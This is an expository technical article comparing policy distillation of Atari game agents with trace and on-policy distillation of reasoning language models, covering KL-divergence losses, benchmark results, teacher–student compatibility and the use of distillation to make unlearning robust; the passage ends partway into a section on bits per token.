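# How distilling game-playing agents differs from distilling reasoning in language models

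## The two kinds of distillation

Distillation trains one neural network, the student, to reproduce the behaviour of another, the teacher. Engineers first used it to compress large classifiers, or groups of them, into a single small network that takes less computation to run. In two later uses, the teacher acquired its skill by reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned it. In policy distillation, the teacher is a game-playing agent, and the student learns to choose moves as the teacher does. Trace distillation uses a language model as the teacher, and the student learns from its reasoning traces, the text the teacher writes while working towards an answer.

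Policy distillation, the kind used for game-playing agents, is older than the distillation of reasoning in language models and is often cited as a precedent for it. Game agents take little compute to train and are easy to evaluate. Researchers can test whether a student keeps its performance under disturbed inputs, on new levels or against an adversary (robustness), and whether it competently pursues a goal other than the rewarded one (goal misgeneralization). How well these results carry over to language models depends on which parts of the two procedures match.

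### Policies, soft targets and KL divergence

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For an Atari agent, the situation is the last few frames on the screen, and the actions are at most 18 joystick moves. For a language model, the situation is all the text so far, including the prompt, and the actions are tokens, the words and word fragments in its vocabulary. An answer of 5,000 tokens is therefore a sequence of 5,000 actions.

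Suppose an obstacle is approaching in a game, and the player can go left, go right or stay put. The teacher's policy gives these actions probabilities of 0.50, 0.48 and 0.02. A student that sees only the teacher's top choice learns to go left. The full set of probabilities, called a soft target, also shows that going right is almost as good and that staying put is a mistake.

Training on soft targets needs a measure of how far the student's distribution is from the teacher's. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the same actions,

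$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_a P(a)\,\ln\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

The KL divergence between the teacher's and student's action distributions is zero when they are identical, and its value depends on which comes first. Forward KL puts the teacher first and averages over the actions the teacher would take, while reverse KL puts the student first and averages over the student's own actions. Two imperfect students of the teacher above show how much the order matters.

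| | Left | Right | Stay | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.02 | | |
| One-sided student | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.20 | 0.56 |
| Spread-out student | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.90 |

Forward KL ranks the spread-out student higher because it heavily penalizes the one-sided student for almost dropping "right", an action the teacher takes nearly half the time. Reverse KL ranks the one-sided student higher because the spread-out student stays put 40% of the time, which the teacher almost never does. The one-sided student plays the game better, since it nearly always dodges. Because a perfect copy scores zero on both measures, the choice between them matters only when the student cannot match the teacher exactly, as *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) points out.

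### An Atari agent as teacher

*Policy Distillation* (Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2015) used deep Q-networks (DQNs) as teachers. A DQN takes a few consecutive frames as input and estimates the total future reward for each available action, with later rewards counting for less. These estimates are called action values, or Q-values, and the agent takes the action with the highest one. A DQN therefore gives a student values to copy rather than probabilities.

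The procedure began with one DQN for each of ten Atari games, trained in the usual way and then frozen. Each of these teachers then played its game, starting with up to 30 idle steps and taking 5% of its actions at random, which made the play cover more of the game. A buffer held ten hours of play at a time, storing the frames and the teacher's values for every action. After each new hour of play, the student received 10,000 small training updates on data from the buffer. Each student used 500 hours of play, or about 27 million decisions, less than half of what its teacher had needed to learn the game.

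The teacher's play generated every situation in the buffer. Training a student on situations it did not produce is called off-policy distillation. Rusu and colleagues contrasted this with DAgger, an older imitation-learning algorithm in which the student's own play generates some of the training situations.

To turn values into a soft target they used the softmax function, with a temperature τ that controls how sharp the result is:

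$$p(a) = \frac{e^{Q(a)/\tau}}{\sum_b e^{Q(b)/\tau}}$$

If the values for left, right and stay are 1.00, 0.98 and 0.90, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of 0.35, 0.34 and 0.31, which nearly erases the teacher's preference. A temperature of 0.01 gives 0.88, 0.12 and almost zero. Work on classifiers had usually raised the temperature, because a classifier's output is already peaked and softening it reveals the relative probabilities of the other classes. Action values are often nearly equal because one move seldom changes much at 15 decisions a second, so the game-playing targets needed sharpening. The team tried 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 and chose 0.01. A student with fresh initialization, meaning new random weights, then learned to minimize the forward KL between these targets and its own output.

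They compared this loss with two alternatives, using students with the same architecture as the teacher. Mean squared error trains the student to reproduce the values themselves, while negative log-likelihood trains it to predict only the teacher's best action. The figures are percentages of the teacher's score.

| Game | Squared error | Best action only | KL, τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 33.9 | 77.6 | 94.7 |
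| Freeway | 99.4 | 101.4 | 103.5 |
| Pong | 94.4 | 94.9 | 100.9 |
| Q*bert | 122.2 | 147.6 | 155.0 |

Squared error did worst, even though training reduced it, because a student can have a low error and still pick the wrong action. In the three-action example, a student that outputs 0.98, 1.00 and 0.90 does this with a squared error of only 0.0008. Copying only the best action has the opposite weakness. It treats a near-tie as a clear preference, which amplifies the noise in an imperfect teacher. The KL loss at a low temperature is close to best-action copying, and would become the same as the temperature fell to zero, but it still shows the student which actions are nearly tied.

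The ranking is the same in all four games, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. The teachers on Freeway and Pong already scored close to the maximum, so most of the difference comes from Breakout and Q*bert. The team also used these four games to set the temperature.

A DQN teacher had about 1.69 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Across all ten games, students with 428,000 parameters (25% of the teacher's size) had a geometric mean score of 108.3% of the teacher's, compared with 101.7% for students with 113,000 (7%) and 83.9% for students with 62,000 (4%). Results varied widely by game. The smallest student scored 137.4% of its teacher's score on Seaquest, while on Space Invaders the three students scored 78.6%, 49.4% and 20.9%, from largest to smallest.

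Many Atari games play out identically if the player repeats the same actions, so a network could in principle score well by memorizing a sequence of moves. Rusu and colleagues guarded against this by starting their tests partway into games that professional human players had begun. They sampled 100 positions per game from the first fifth of those episodes, discarded the points the human had collected, and let the agent play on for up to 30 minutes. The training data included no human play. High scores from these positions are good evidence that the agent wasn't relying on memorized moves, but weaker evidence of how it would handle larger changes, because the graphics, rules and reward were the same as in training.

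### A reasoning model as teacher

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI published *DeepSeek-R1*, which described a reasoning model of the same name and six smaller models distilled from it. DeepSeek-AI built the teacher from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a language model with 671 billion parameters. It first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand worked examples, then applied reinforcement learning on mathematics, code, science and logic. This training mainly rewarded correct final answers and gave a smaller reward for keeping to one language.

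Once that stage converged, the company used the resulting checkpoint (a saved state of the model) to generate the traces. For each problem, it sampled several responses and kept only the correct ones. It checked correctness with fixed rules where possible, and otherwise used another model, DeepSeek-V3, to compare the response with a reference answer. It also removed traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or code blocks. This left about 600,000 reasoning samples. About 200,000 other samples, on tasks such as writing, factual questions and translation, came largely from DeepSeek-V3's training data.

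The revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the collection has 395,285 samples in mathematics, 211,129 in code, 177,812 in general use, and about 10,000 each in science and logic. The samples average 5,355 tokens, so the collection holds roughly 4.3 billion tokens.

The traces used to train the students came from an intermediate checkpoint rather than the final R1, which is usually described as the teacher. DeepSeek-AI then used the same 800,000 samples to train R1 itself, before a second round of reinforcement learning that added rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness.

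The students were existing open models from two families: Qwen2.5 at 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama 3 at 8 and 70 billion. All of them had been through pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict ordinary text, so each began with a pretrained prior, meaning knowledge and habits that did not come from this teacher. DeepSeek-AI fine-tuned them for two to three passes over the data and did not add reinforcement learning, although it had found that doing so brought significant further gains.

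The loss is the standard one for supervised fine-tuning. For a prompt x and a trace y,

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_t \ln \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the student's policy and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the trace before token t. In form this is the best-action loss of the Atari experiments. The target, however, is a token that the teacher happened to sample, where the Atari student saw the action with the highest value. Over many samples the frequencies stand in for the missing probabilities: Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post from an AI company, describes sampled sequences as an unbiased estimate of the teacher's distribution. Keeping only correct answers changes that distribution, so the R1 students were copying the teacher on its successful attempts.

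On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high-school students, the distilled Qwen models solved 28.9% of problems at 1.5 billion parameters, 55.5% at 7 billion and 72.6% at 32 billion, averaged over repeated attempts. R1 solved 79.8%. GPT-4o, a widely used model at the time that did not have this kind of training, solved 9.3%.

### Distillation against direct reinforcement learning

To test whether the 32-billion-parameter student would have done as well by learning directly from reward, DeepSeek-AI ran reinforcement learning on the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, for more than 10,000 steps with mathematics, code and science problems. *DeepSeek-R1* gives both sets of scores as percentages.

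| Benchmark | Reinforcement learning only | Distilled from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 |

Both models started from the same weights, so the gap comes from the training. The comparison does not hold total compute equal, though, because the distilled model also benefits from the reinforcement learning used to train its teacher, a network about twenty times its size. DeepSeek-AI concluded that distillation is economical and that small models trained by large-scale reinforcement learning may not catch up with distilled ones. It added that advancing beyond the current frontier may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

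Reinforcement learning has had mixed results on smaller models. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that in early experiments it brought no meaningful gain on AIME for a 7-billion-parameter model or a 16-billion-parameter one, and that the models fell into repetition as their responses grew longer. But a different 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2-Math-7B, reached 22.3% on AIME 2024 after about 10,000 updates, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. So small models can learn to reason from reward if the base model is suitable. Distillation has taken them further, with a distilled 7-billion-parameter student scoring 55.5%, though that student started from a newer base, which may explain part of the gap.

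Rusu and colleagues had noticed the same pattern in games. Their students matched the teacher at a fraction of its size, while small DQN agents trained directly did considerably worse. The researchers suggested that a network needs spare capacity during Q-learning because it has to represent a succession of different policies before it settles, and must quickly absorb the rare episodes that go well. The final policy needs much less capacity, so a small network can represent a policy that it could not have learned through Q-learning.

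The explanation also fits the language-model results, and it is the best argument for treating the Atari work as a precedent. But Rusu's team offered it as speculation. They did not train a 428,000-parameter DQN on their ten games for comparison, so the remark about small DQN agents relies on an earlier paper by Mnih and colleagues (2013). The outcomes also differ, since the quarter-size Atari student beat its teacher on average, whereas no R1 student matched R1 on AIME.

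### Distillation on the student's own text

Both procedures so far train the student on situations the teacher produced. At test time the student has to continue from its own moves or its own words, and an early slip can take it somewhere the training data never went. On-policy distillation changes the source of the situations. The student writes, and the teacher scores what it wrote. With prompts x from a collection D, student $\pi_\theta$ and teacher $\pi_T$, the objective to minimize is

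$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \left[ \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_T(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big) \right]$$

The subscript $y \sim \pi_\theta$ means that the student generates the text, which makes the method on-policy. The KL term is reverse KL because the student comes first. Song and Zheng treat these as separate choices, which is useful because one can also apply forward KL to the student's text or reverse KL to the teacher's.

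In the version that Thinking Machines describe, the student generates a response as it would in reinforcement learning. The teacher then processes the response once and returns the probability it would have given to each token. The penalty for each token is the student's log-probability minus the teacher's, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning update trains the student on these penalties. In the three-action example, the spread-out student would receive a penalty of ln(0.40/0.02), or 3.0, each time it stayed put, and a reward of about 0.5 each time it dodged. Averaged over the student's own choices, this gives the penalty of 0.90 in the table. In this version, a token's penalty doesn't account for its effect on later tokens.

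The penalty measures disagreement with the teacher rather than error. In an example from Thinking Machines, a small model treats a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic. The tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning received heavy penalties, but the wrong final answer did not, because it followed predictably from the preceding text. The teacher's judgement can also get worse on text it would never have written. Song and Zheng cite work on mathematics in which a fixed teacher's continuations became less accurate as the student's opening got longer.

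The best-known early result comes from Qwen3, a model family from 2025. Its developers started with a student that had already been trained on teacher traces and scored 55.0% on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning raised its score to 67.6% using 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% using 1,800. Thinking Machines, which quotes these figures, ran a similar experiment and went from 60% to 70% in about 150 steps. It estimated that further training on teacher traces would have taken 9 to 30 times as much compute, though this relies on extrapolating how much such training would have improved the score.

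In 2026 the method became a regular part of building large models, usually with several teachers. A developer trains separate experts by reinforcement learning, one for mathematics, one for coding and so on, and distils them into a single student, choosing the teacher by the type of prompt. *P²-MOPD* (2026) lists reports from Xiaomi, DeepSeek, NVIDIA and the Kimi team that use this approach. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) names MiMo-V2-Flash, DeepSeek-V4, Nemotron-Cascade 2 and KAT-Coder-V2, and notes that DeepSeek-V4 had more than ten teachers. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the model's developers compute the reverse KL over the whole vocabulary at every position, which gives steadier gradients than scoring only the sampled token. The model in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) has two teachers, one for reasoning and agentic tasks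 and one for helpfulness, safety and conversation. According to *Branch and Consolidate* (2026), NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra adds an earlier checkpoint of the student as a teacher for areas that no expert covers, to limit forgetting.

The case for this approach over plain trace distillation is less settled than its popularity suggests. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) rejects fine-tuning on teacher traces because the student then gets no guidance in the states its own mistakes lead to. But *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a finding that well-tuned off-policy distillation matches the multi-teacher method. *Branch and Consolidate* cites another that fine-tuning on filtered expert responses can recover most of the gain when the experts stay close to the student, as experts that branch from the student's own base model often do. These findings provide little evidence about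 small students of much larger teachers.

Distilling game agents thus differs from distilling language models in four respects. On-policy distillation removes one of these differences but widens another. The student again learns to match the teacher's probabilities, as in the Atari work, but it does so in situations that it produces itself.

| | Policy distillation, as in Rusu and colleagues | Trace distillation, as in *DeepSeek-R1* | On-policy distillation of language models |
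|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Random | Pretrained on general text | Pretrained, and usually fine-tuned already |
| What the student copies | Soft targets over at most 18 actions, computed from action values | The tokens of written traces, without their probabilities | The teacher's probabilities, for the sampled token or the whole vocabulary |
| Source of situations | The teacher's play, with 5% random actions | The teacher's text, filtered for correct answers | The student's own text |
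| Range of tasks | One game per student in the main experiments, ten at most | Mathematics, code, science, logic, writing, general questions | Similarly broad, often with one teacher per field |

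## Random networks and pretrained students

A student's starting weights determine how much it has to learn from the teacher's data. An Atari student starts with random weights, so it learns everything from recordings of the teacher's play. A language model that trains on reasoning traces can already read, write and do a fair amount of mathematics, and distillation builds on those skills.

### What a fresh student has to learn

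The frames and action values that Rusu and colleagues recorded don't label the ball, the paddle or the enemy ships, so the student has to learn which pixels matter. The team shows two Pong frames that differ by only a few pixels but have different action values, and two Space Invaders frames that look very different but have almost the same values. A randomly initialized student has to learn to tell the Pong frames apart and to treat the Space Invaders frames alike.

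The student learns the rules of the game only indirectly. It receives no score and never has to predict the next frame, so it needs to represent how a ball bounces only as far as the bounce affects the next move. It learns its strategy from the teacher's choices, while a DQN has to discover one by trial and error, which probably explains why the students needed less than half as much play as their teachers.

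The largest student, with 6.8 million parameters, learned ten games at once and used 34,000 hours of play, 68 times as much as the other students. Rusu and colleagues point out that Atari images are very diverse and lack the common statistics of natural images. When they mapped this student's internal activations, the games remained distinct even in the last fully connected layer. This suggests that the network reused only part of what it learned from one game in the others.

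### A thousand traces

A pretrained student can improve a great deal with very little teacher data. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, and had Google's reasoning model Gemini Flash Thinking write a reasoning trace for each. They kept only 1,000 questions, taking 384 from sources they trusted and the rest from questions that two Qwen2.5 models had failed to solve, spreading these across subjects and favouring long traces. The student was one of those two models, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and fine-tuning it took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 processors.

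The student's score on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 rose from 8 correct answers (26.7%) to 15 (50.0%). It reached 17 when the researchers made it work longer by adding the word "Wait" each time it was about to stop. Without that addition, its score on GPQA Diamond rose from 49.0% to 56.6%. *LIMO* (2025) reports similar figures from 817 samples, with 57.1% on AIME and 94.8% on the MATH benchmark.

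| | Atari student | *s1* student | DeepSeek's 32B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Random | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-32B |
| Parameters | 0.06 to 1.7 million | 32 billion | 32 billion |
| Teacher data | 500 hours of play, or 108 million frames | 1,000 traces | 800,000 samples |
| Decisions to copy | 27 million | About 5 million, if the traces are as long as R1's | 4.3 billion |

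Comparing a thousand traces with 108 million frames exaggerates the difference, because every token in a trace is a decision. Counted by decisions, the *s1* student had perhaps a fifth as much to copy as an Atari student. Atari frames are also repetitive, since little changes on the screen in a fifteenth of a second. Still, the *s1* student's five million tokens would not teach a random network to write English, let alone solve competition mathematics. They were enough for the *s1* student because it had been pretrained.

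### New ability or existing ability

*LIMO* proposes that such results are possible because current models may already contain rich mathematical knowledge from pretraining, which a few hundred well-chosen traces are enough to draw out. Two findings from *s1* support this hypothesis. An automated grader judged only 53.6% of the thousand traces correct, so the student improved while imitating many wrong solutions. Training on all 59,000 traces also brought no substantial gain over the selected 1,000, although more problems should have helped if the student had mainly been acquiring mathematical facts.

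DeepSeek's student, however, reached 72.6% with 800 times as many samples, and Muennighoff and colleagues leave open whether a thousand samples could match that score. DeepSeek's teacher model, R1, also scored about 20 points higher on AIME 2024 than the Gemini model, which scored 60.0%. The student's higher score may therefore come from the better teacher, the larger dataset or both.

Scores from single attempts can't settle the matter, because they rise both when a model solves new problems and when it solves familiar ones more reliably. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, therefore used pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a problem that the model solves with probability p on each attempt,

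$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A problem that a model solves 1% of the time adds almost nothing to its single-attempt score, but the model has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. The two measures can rank models in opposite orders. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an uneven model solves two problems 90% of the time and a third 0.3% of the time, while an even model solves all three half the time. The uneven model averages 60% on single attempts and the even one 50%, but with 256 attempts the uneven model reaches 85% and the even one 100%.

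Yue and colleagues found this pattern when they applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5-7B. The figures are percentages on 821 held-out competition problems.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Reinforcement learning nearly tripled the model's single-attempt score, but the trained model no longer solved some problems that the base model occasionally solved. Five other reinforcement-learning algorithms gave similar results after 150 steps. On AIME 2024, a reinforcement-trained 7B model solved 19 problems at least once, and its base model solved those 19 and four more.

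Lucky guesses could account for some of this. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. The researchers therefore removed problems whose answers the base model could guess without reasoning, and read the solutions that reached the right answer on the hardest problems left. The base model had solved seven of these. The researchers could judge its solutions to six, and five of those six had at least one sound solution.

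DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter student, by contrast, stayed well above its own base model at every value of k, and Yue and colleagues concluded that the traces had given it reasoning patterns that the base lacked. They explain the difference by comparing language models with game agents. Agents for Atari and Go often start from scratch and can keep improving. Language has too many possible sequences to start from scratch, so reinforcement learning relies on the pretrained prior to produce some correct answers. Text that the prior makes unlikely is usually nonsense and earns no reward, so training rarely leads the model beyond the prior. Traces from a stronger model avoid this problem because the student doesn't have to find them by exploring.

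Kim and colleagues then asked what in the traces had expanded the range of problems the student could solve. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with two distilled versions of it, one made by DeepSeek and one they trained themselves on traces from QwQ-32B, another reasoning model. For their own version, they used only problems that the base model had solved at least once in 256 attempts, hoping to pass on the teacher's manner of reasoning without any new mathematical knowledge.

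The accuracy of Kim's own student on MATH-500 rose from 60% to 68%, but its lead over the base disappeared as the number of attempts, k, increased. DeepSeek's student kept its lead. It solved 70.0% of AIME 2025 within 256 attempts, while the base solved 56.7% and did no better with 512. The contrast was clearest on 18 hard MATH-500 problems, which the base had solved between one and four times in 256 attempts. Kim's student never solved seven of these, compared with two for DeepSeek's.

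Kim and colleagues conclude that distillation extends what a student can solve only when it brings new knowledge, but their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of knowledge. Their student trained on at most 30,000 traces, while DeepSeek's trained on 800,000 samples from a different teacher and a wider set of problems. The lead on AIME 2025 is also only four problems. A better test would hold the teacher and the number of traces fixed and change only whether the base model could already solve the problems.

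Another of their results complicates the claim that reinforcement learning only makes existing answers more frequent. Fine-tuning the 1.5B base on its own correct answers raised its test accuracy from 62.6% to 63.4%. Fine-tuning it on the correct answers of its reinforcement-trained version raised accuracy to 74.2%, close to that version's own 74.8%. Reinforcement learning had therefore produced better training data, even though pass@256 had stayed at about 97%.

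Later work supports both sides. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Liu and colleagues found solutions in reinforcement-trained models that were absent from the base model. It also describes experiments on synthetic tasks by Yuan and colleagues and by Cheng and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning extended a model's abilities only if fine-tuning had first taught it the component skills. Fine-tuning on complete reasoning traces did not have this effect. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) disputes the limit that Yue and colleagues describe.

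Studies of the networks' internals also disagree. According to Hu and colleagues, Park and colleagues found that distillation creates new attention heads that contribute to reasoning. Attention heads are the components that move information between positions in a text. Ward and colleagues found that base models already contain the internal signals for backtracking, and that further training puts those signals to use.

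Both sides may be right about different data. A small set of traces on problems within the student's reach mainly makes the student more reliable. Hundreds of thousands of traces from a much stronger teacher also seem to help it solve problems it couldn't solve before, although the evidence comes mostly from DeepSeek's students. The dispute doesn't arise in Rusu's experiments, because an untrained Atari network has no hidden skill for the data to draw out.

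### A stronger teacher that fails to help

Pretrained students also have habits that affect which teachers they can learn from. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*. Most of their models derive from two students that DeepSeek distilled from R1, here called R1-1.5B and R1-7B. Further training with reinforcement learning turned R1-1.5B into JustRL-1.5B and R1-7B into Skywork-7B. The team trained on about 17,000 mathematics problems and measured accuracy on three competitions, averaging over 16 answers per problem.

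| Student | Teacher | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| R1-1.5B | JustRL-1.5B | Closes over 80% of the gap to the teacher |
| R1-1.5B | R1-7B | No improvement |
| R1-1.5B | Skywork-7B | Much larger gain than with R1-7B |
| JustRL-1.5B | R1-1.5B | Falls back to its level before reinforcement learning |
| JustRL-1.5B | R1-7B | Falls back to about the same level |

R1-7B did not help R1-1.5B as a teacher, even though it scores far higher than the student and slightly higher than JustRL-1.5B, which did help. The difference in size doesn't explain the failure, because Skywork-7B is just as large. The student wasn't too small to score higher either, since JustRL-1.5B has the same number of parameters. The same thing happened when R1-7B was the student. It learned from Skywork-7B but gained little from DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter distilled model.

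Li and colleagues attribute this to the models' training data. R1-1.5B and R1-7B trained on the same 800,000 samples, so the larger model may fit that data better without having anything new to pass on. Reinforcement learning gives a teacher something the student hasn't encountered. Likewise, a Qwen3 4B teacher helped a 1.7B student much more after the teacher was trained with reinforcement learning on 57,000 mathematics problems.

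The last two rows of the table are the most surprising. When JustRL-1.5B learned from its own earlier version, it lost everything that reinforcement learning had added. Its score fell in almost the same way when it learned from R1-7B, even though R1-7B scores higher than JustRL-1.5B. On-policy distillation rewards agreement with the teacher rather than correct answers. Reinforcement learning had moved JustRL-1.5B away from behavior that both R1 teachers share, and learning from either one could bring that behavior back.

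This account doesn't explain why R1-7B solves nearly twice as many AIME problems as R1-1.5B if it has nothing new to teach. Its scores do contain useful information. When the researchers compared a correct answer by R1-1.5B with an incorrect one, R1-7B gave the correct answer the higher average score about 75% of the time, compared with 73% for JustRL-1.5B. They suggest that R1-7B's signals for individual tokens conflict and largely cancel out, but they haven't tested this.

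Li and colleagues also found that a teacher works better when it and the student have what they call compatible thinking patterns. They measured this by comparing the two models' 16 most likely next tokens at each point in the student's text and counting how many appeared in both sets. They then trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with two 4B teachers of broadly similar ability. One was Qwen3-4B in its non-thinking mode, which answers without a long reasoning trace. The other was a base model, like the student, that had been further trained with reinforcement learning. The student's likely tokens overlapped more with the second teacher's from the start, and the student learned more from that teacher. Later in training, the overlap became similar for both teachers, but the student trained with the second teacher still scored higher.

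### Why a random network has no pattern to clash

The mathematics of the two KL divergences suggests why existing habits can get in the way. Training raises or lowers the raw scores that the softmax turns into probabilities. If the student gives action a probability $p_a$ and the teacher gives it $q_a$, the upward push on its raw score is

$$\text{forward KL: } q_a - p_a \qquad\qquad \text{reverse KL: } p_a\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) - \ln\frac{p_a}{q_a}\right]$$

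Suppose there are only two actions and the teacher gives one of them a probability of 0.9.

| Student's probability for that action | Push under forward KL | Push under reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (undecided) | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| 0.001 (settled on the other action) | 0.90 | 0.009 |

A student that spreads its probability evenly over the actions gets a large gradient from either loss. If it instead puts nearly all its probability on a different action from the teacher's, forward KL gives an even larger gradient, but reverse KL gives almost none because it weights each action by the student's own probability. A randomly initialized Atari network starts with its probability spread fairly evenly. A pretrained language model already strongly favors particular tokens at most points in a text, and some of these will differ from the teacher's.

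Li's results fit this account. Training only on the likely tokens that both models shared worked almost as well as training on all the student's likely tokens, while training only on the unshared ones did much worse. Before a second attempt with the non-thinking Qwen3-4B teacher, the researchers fine-tuned the student on 200,000 of that teacher's responses. This fine-tuning uses the same loss as trace distillation, which behaves like forward KL. The student then started on-policy distillation with a higher overlap and finished with better scores. But part of the gain may come from the additional data, because the comparison student never saw those responses.

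Ordinary trace distillation therefore avoids the weak training signal, but a strong signal can damage skills that a pretrained student already has, a risk that a random network doesn't face. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a survey by Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), warns that expert traces unlike the student's own text can degrade existing abilities. Researchers have responded by having the student rewrite solutions in its own words, or by training it on the teacher responses to which it already assigns the highest probability.

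We can't tell from the Atari work how much starting from random weights helped, because Rusu's students also used forward KL and learned from the teacher's own play. In one experiment, though, the student had already been trained on earlier versions of its teacher. The team distilled the best version so far of a DQN that was still learning, and replaced the teacher whenever the DQN set a new high score. The student had to replace what it had copied from earlier versions, yet it matched the DQN and played more consistently. But successive versions of one network probably have much in common, so this is an easier case than learning from an unrelated model.

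### Abilities that survive in inherited weights

To isolate the effect of starting weights, two students need the same teacher, loss and data. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) set up this comparison with small language models in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They were studying unlearning, which tries to remove a particular ability from a trained model, such as knowing how to help someone build a weapon. Existing methods tend to suppress the ability without erasing it, and a little fine-tuning brings it back.

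The team trained a model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and treated Korean as the ability to remove. They trained a second model on the English alone and used it as the teacher for two students with the same architecture. One student started from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. Both learned to match the teacher's output probabilities on English and Korean text until the KL divergence was close to zero, so they would behave almost identically in ordinary use.

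The researchers then fine-tuned each model on Korean for 500 steps, trying several learning rates and keeping the worst case. The student with inherited weights relearned Korean quickly. The student with random weights learned it about as slowly as the teacher, which had never trained on Korean. They got the same result with arithmetic, where the aim was to keep addition and subtraction and remove multiplication and division.

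In practice, nobody has a perfect teacher that never saw the unwanted material. Lee and colleagues therefore suppressed the bilingual model's Korean with one of three standard unlearning methods, then distilled the result into a random network. They call this Unlearn-and-Distill. The new students resisted relearning much better than models that had only gone through unlearning, and some were almost as resistant as a model trained on filtered data. The results depend on how well the teacher unlearned. In arithmetic, the best unlearning method left the teacher with 80% accuracy on the skills to keep and 1.3% on those to remove. Another method left its teacher with 62% and 6.8%, and the student distilled from that teacher was less resistant.

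These experiments show that an ability can remain in a network's weights after it has disappeared from the network's behaviour. The distilled R1 models started from the weights of Qwen and Llama models, so they may have kept abilities that never appear in R1's traces. Testing a student's answers might not reveal these abilities, even if the student matched its teacher perfectly. An Atari student that starts with random weights has to get all its abilities from its training data.

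The evidence has limits. The models were tiny by current standards, and the removed abilities were broad ones that the team had deliberately trained in, though Lee and colleagues also report better resistance to relearning on a benchmark of knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction. They measure how quickly an ability returns, and the fresh students could still learn Korean with enough training. The experiments don't test whether a way of reasoning survives the way a language does.

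Starting afresh is also expensive. Even the small English-only model needed a billion tokens, nearly 200 times the estimated size of the *s1* data. The inherited weights that let a thousand traces go so far are the same ones that can carry unwanted abilities. To find a compromise, Lee and colleagues partly damaged the weights of the unlearned model before distilling into them:

$$\theta_{\text{start}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

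Here N is a set of random weights, β sets the scale of the noise, and α sets how much of the old network to replace. The student inherits all of the old network's weights when α is 0 and starts from random weights when α and β are both 1. More damage made the removed ability harder to restore, but repairing the network took more compute. At its strongest setting, the method produced a model that resisted relearning as well as one trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and it used 60 to 80% of the compute.

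## Copying actions and copying written reasoning

The teacher's labels limit what a student can learn, regardless of its starting weights. An Atari label gives the action but doesn't show how the teacher chose it. A reasoning trace contains steps between the question and the answer, and a student that learns to write such steps can also use them on new problems.

### Bits per action and bits per token

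One bit of information is enough to choose between two equally likely options, so a label that picks one of N options can carry at most log₂ N bits. The maximum is 4.2 bits for one of 18 Atari actions and 17.2 bits for one token from a vocabulary of 150,000, which is about the size of Qwen2.5's.

A label reaches this ceiling only if the student considers every option equally likely. Otherwise the label carries as many bits as the student is surprised to see it:

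$$I(y_t) = -\log_2 \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

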